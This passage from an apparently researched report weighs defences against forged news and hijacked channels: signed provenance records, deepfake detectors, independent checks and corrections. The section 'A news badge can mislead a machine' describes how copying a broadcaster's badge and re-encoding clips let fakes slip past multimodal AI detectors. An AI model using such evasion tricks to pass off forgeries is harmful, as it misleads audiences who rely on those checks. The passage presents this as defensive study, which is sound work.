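A newsroom could have a problem similar to Nikon's. If its publishing system signed everything automatically, an intruder in that system could give a forgery the newsroom's valid signature.

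#### Who uses the records, and who sees them

Support for the standard is growing, though much of the evidence comes from its promoters. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members and highlights the Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera. In May, Canon (2026) announced a signing system for news organisations using two of its cameras, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

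However, records often don't reach the viewer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that taking a screenshot or converting to another format can remove them. A watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself, may survive and help someone find the original record.

In March 2026, a journalist at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms used these signals to label AI content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that the journalist posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the posts, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. The results depended on the tool that made the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled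 everything made with OpenAI's models, so the system can work when companies use compatible signals.

Viewers may also misunderstand a provenance record they do see. In a 2023 experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues found that provenance information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, as intended. But an incomplete or invalid record sometimes made them disbelieve accurate ones, because they took a problem with the record as a sign that the picture was false. The experiment showed people the information, so it can't tell us how many would look for it themselves.

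The standard is free to use, but newsrooms need compatible cameras and have to manage certificates. If audiences learn to expect a signature, they may also dismiss genuine footage of an attack from witnesses whose phones don't add one.

### Detecting synthetic content

Detection programs look for traces that AI leaves in pictures or sound, such as odd patterns in fine detail or unnatural changes between frames. They can be very accurate on the laboratory collections that researchers use to build them and much less accurate elsewhere. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard collection fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes.

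Accuracy alone can hide how many real videos a detector flags as fake. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan et al., 2026) therefore tested 18 detectors set to flag only 1% of real videos. The test used 10,000 videos and imitated the compression that happens when people repost clips on social media. The best detector caught 14.1% of the fakes.

Suppose a platform used the detector on 100,000 videos, of which 1,000 were fake. It would catch 141 fakes and wrongly flag 990 genuine videos, so about seven out of eight flagged videos would be genuine. A flag would still be useful evidence, because a fake would be about 14 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine video. A pass would be very weak evidence that a video was genuine, because a fake would be about 87% as likely to pass as a genuine video.

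Fake photographs are no easier to detect. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), no detector caught more than 13.5% of fake images when set to flag 5% of real ones. These tests mostly used free research software, and paid services may do better. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial services typically beat both general AI models and free detectors, though it used only 100 images. Results for audio are more promising. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that the best tools confidently identified fake audio even after heavy alteration.

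#### A news badge can mislead a machine

One recent experiment connects detection with channels. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 150 real clips of events such as wars and disasters with AI versions from nine generators, then tested detectors built on AI models that process both pictures and language.

| Version of the clips | AI clips caught |
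|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% |
| Re-encoded | 29.9% |
| Re-encoded, with a news badge | 14.0% |
| Re-encoded, smaller, fewer frames, with a news badge | 1.4% |

The badge more than halved the share of fakes that the detectors caught, even though it didn't change the scene. It also made them accept more of the real clips, 88.5% instead of 79.1%. The detectors may have learned to associate news graphics with genuine footage, or the badge may have disturbed the patterns they rely on. In either case, a forger could evade them more easily by copying a broadcaster's graphics, without breaking into its systems.

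AI companies' own detectors avoid part of this problem by looking for signals the companies put in their products' output. According to EBU Spotlight, OpenAI's tool looks for a hidden watermark and C2PA data, but it checks only still images and audio. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors from six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors.

#### Accusing genuine pictures

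False alarms can also do harm, because they give people a reason to dismiss the truth. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial tools on 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. Overall, the tools labelled the photographs AI-generated 13.3% of the time. Two tools made no mistakes and one made six, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

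During the war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to refute rumours that he was dead or badly injured. Social media users then shared a detector's result that rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Comparison with other footage of the same café confirmed that the video was genuine.

#### What even a perfect detector would miss

A detector tests how a file was made, not whether its message is true, so it can't expose a false caption on a genuine clip, such as the Kim Jong-un speech. Software that recognises AI writing would also be little help in identifying false text, since people can write falsehoods themselves and newsrooms can use AI to write true sentences.

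This limit matters a great deal for hijacks, because only three of the 15 cases of captured broadcasts, alert systems and news sites described earlier definitely or probably involved AI. In one of the three, the AI newsreader in the Emirates, the hackers announced the intrusion themselves. A perfect detector could therefore have exposed at most two of the 15 attacks, the Zelensky deepfake and the false Putin address.

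Better security could in principle have stopped almost all of the cases on the list. But using this list to compare security with detectors is partly circular, because every case began with someone taking over a channel. Detectors would look much more useful on a list of scam adverts and fraudulent video calls.

### A second source and a quick correction

People can limit the damage from a forgery by checking it against a source that the attacker doesn't control. In the dam example, a report from the trusted channel left the viewer 90% sure that the dam had collapsed. Suppose she then checks a second station, which would report a real collapse nine times out of ten, and finds no mention of one. That silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which cuts her belief to 47%. Silence in the first few minutes would be weaker evidence, because the station's reporters might not have heard yet.

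The calculation works only if the second source is independent. Ukraine's wider warning network was independent enough of the Air Alert app to keep working while the app was down, but the loudspeakers that repeated the app's false alarm gave no independent confirmation of it.

Duplicating a channel can make it easier to hijack. Radio World's *FCC Warns of Cybersecurity Risks After Texas, Virginia Breaches* reports that both stations in the late 2025 hijacks blamed backup equipment. One was using its backup transmitter site, and at the other, silence had triggered a backup audio source, which led to the break-in.

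Backups help warnings get through when a system fails, but people also need independent checks to protect them from false messages. Suppose each of two separate alert systems has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year. If either can set off the sirens, the chance of a false alarm that year is about 2%. If the sirens sound only when both systems signal an alert, a false alarm becomes very unlikely, but a fault in either system could block a real warning. An alert service may do better to let either system set off the sirens and make it easy for people to check the other.

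People look for confirmation, as many did in Hawaii, but checking takes time. That makes it a better defence against a false story about a politician than against a false missile warning, because waiting for a second source could be fatal if the warning were real.

#### Warnings before a forgery

Nobody can tell how much Ukraine's advance warning contributed to the failure of the Zelensky deepfake, but researchers have tested general warnings about deepfakes. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran two survey experiments before the 2020 American election and found that such warnings didn't help people spot manipulated videos. The warnings made people more likely to think any video they watched was fake, including real ones.

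A warning about a particular video works better, but still only partly, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment. It also requires someone to identify the forgery before the audience sees it, and there is rarely time for that when a broadcast is hijacked.

#### Corrections afterwards

Correcting a false story just after people read it may work better than warning them beforehand. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or just after each one. A week later, people who had seen the tags after the headlines made 25.3% fewer mistakes about which headlines were accurate than people who had seen no tags. The reduction was 8.6% for tags shown with the headlines and 5.7% for tags shown beforehand.

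That result applies to lasting beliefs, not to decisions that people make within minutes. The participants also saw a correction for every headline, which rarely happens on social media. Indicator reported in September 2026 that Instagram's crowdsourced fact-checks covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The owner of a hijacked newsletter or app, however, can send the correction to the same people who received the forgery.

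Corrections can't restore all the trust that people lose after a false alarm. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that deaths and injuries were higher in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Those warnings were honest mistakes, but repeated hijacks of an alert app could have a similar effect. Frequent announcements that the app might have been hacked could also do some of this damage, because they give users a reason to hesitate when a real missile is coming.

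### Which defence fits which attack

Nobody seems to have tested all four defences against the same attacks, so there is no good measure of which prevents the most harm for its cost. The table gives rough judgements about five cases from earlier sections.

| Attack | Securing the channel | Signed records | Detector | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts on the Air Alert app | Could stop it | Little use if the system signs its own alerts | Nothing to find | Useful, but slow for a missile |
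| False AP tweet | Could stop it | Little use if the account signs its own posts | Nothing to find | Worked within about two minutes |
| Zelensky deepfake on hacked sites | Could stop the hack, but not copies elsewhere | Useful only if viewers expect a signature | Could help | Zelensky answered the same day |
| Fake RTÉ bulletin on Facebook | No use | Useful only if viewers expect a signature | Could help | RTÉ could deny it |
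| Arup video call | No use | Little use on an ordinary call | Could help | A call to head office could have exposed it |

Securing the channel is the strongest defence against attacks that depend on capturing one, and it works however realistic the forgery is. This fits the channel view, but securing the channel doesn't help in the bottom two rows of the table. An independent check could help in all five rows because it tests the message itself. Its main weakness is that it is slow, so the case for spending on channel security is strongest for alert systems and market-moving accounts, whose audiences act before they can check.

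The FCC could estimate how many break-ins the precautions in its rule prevent by recording every known hijack for a few years before and after September 2026, along with whether each station had followed the rule. To estimate the harm prevented, it would also have to ask listeners what they believed and did during the hijacks that still happened.
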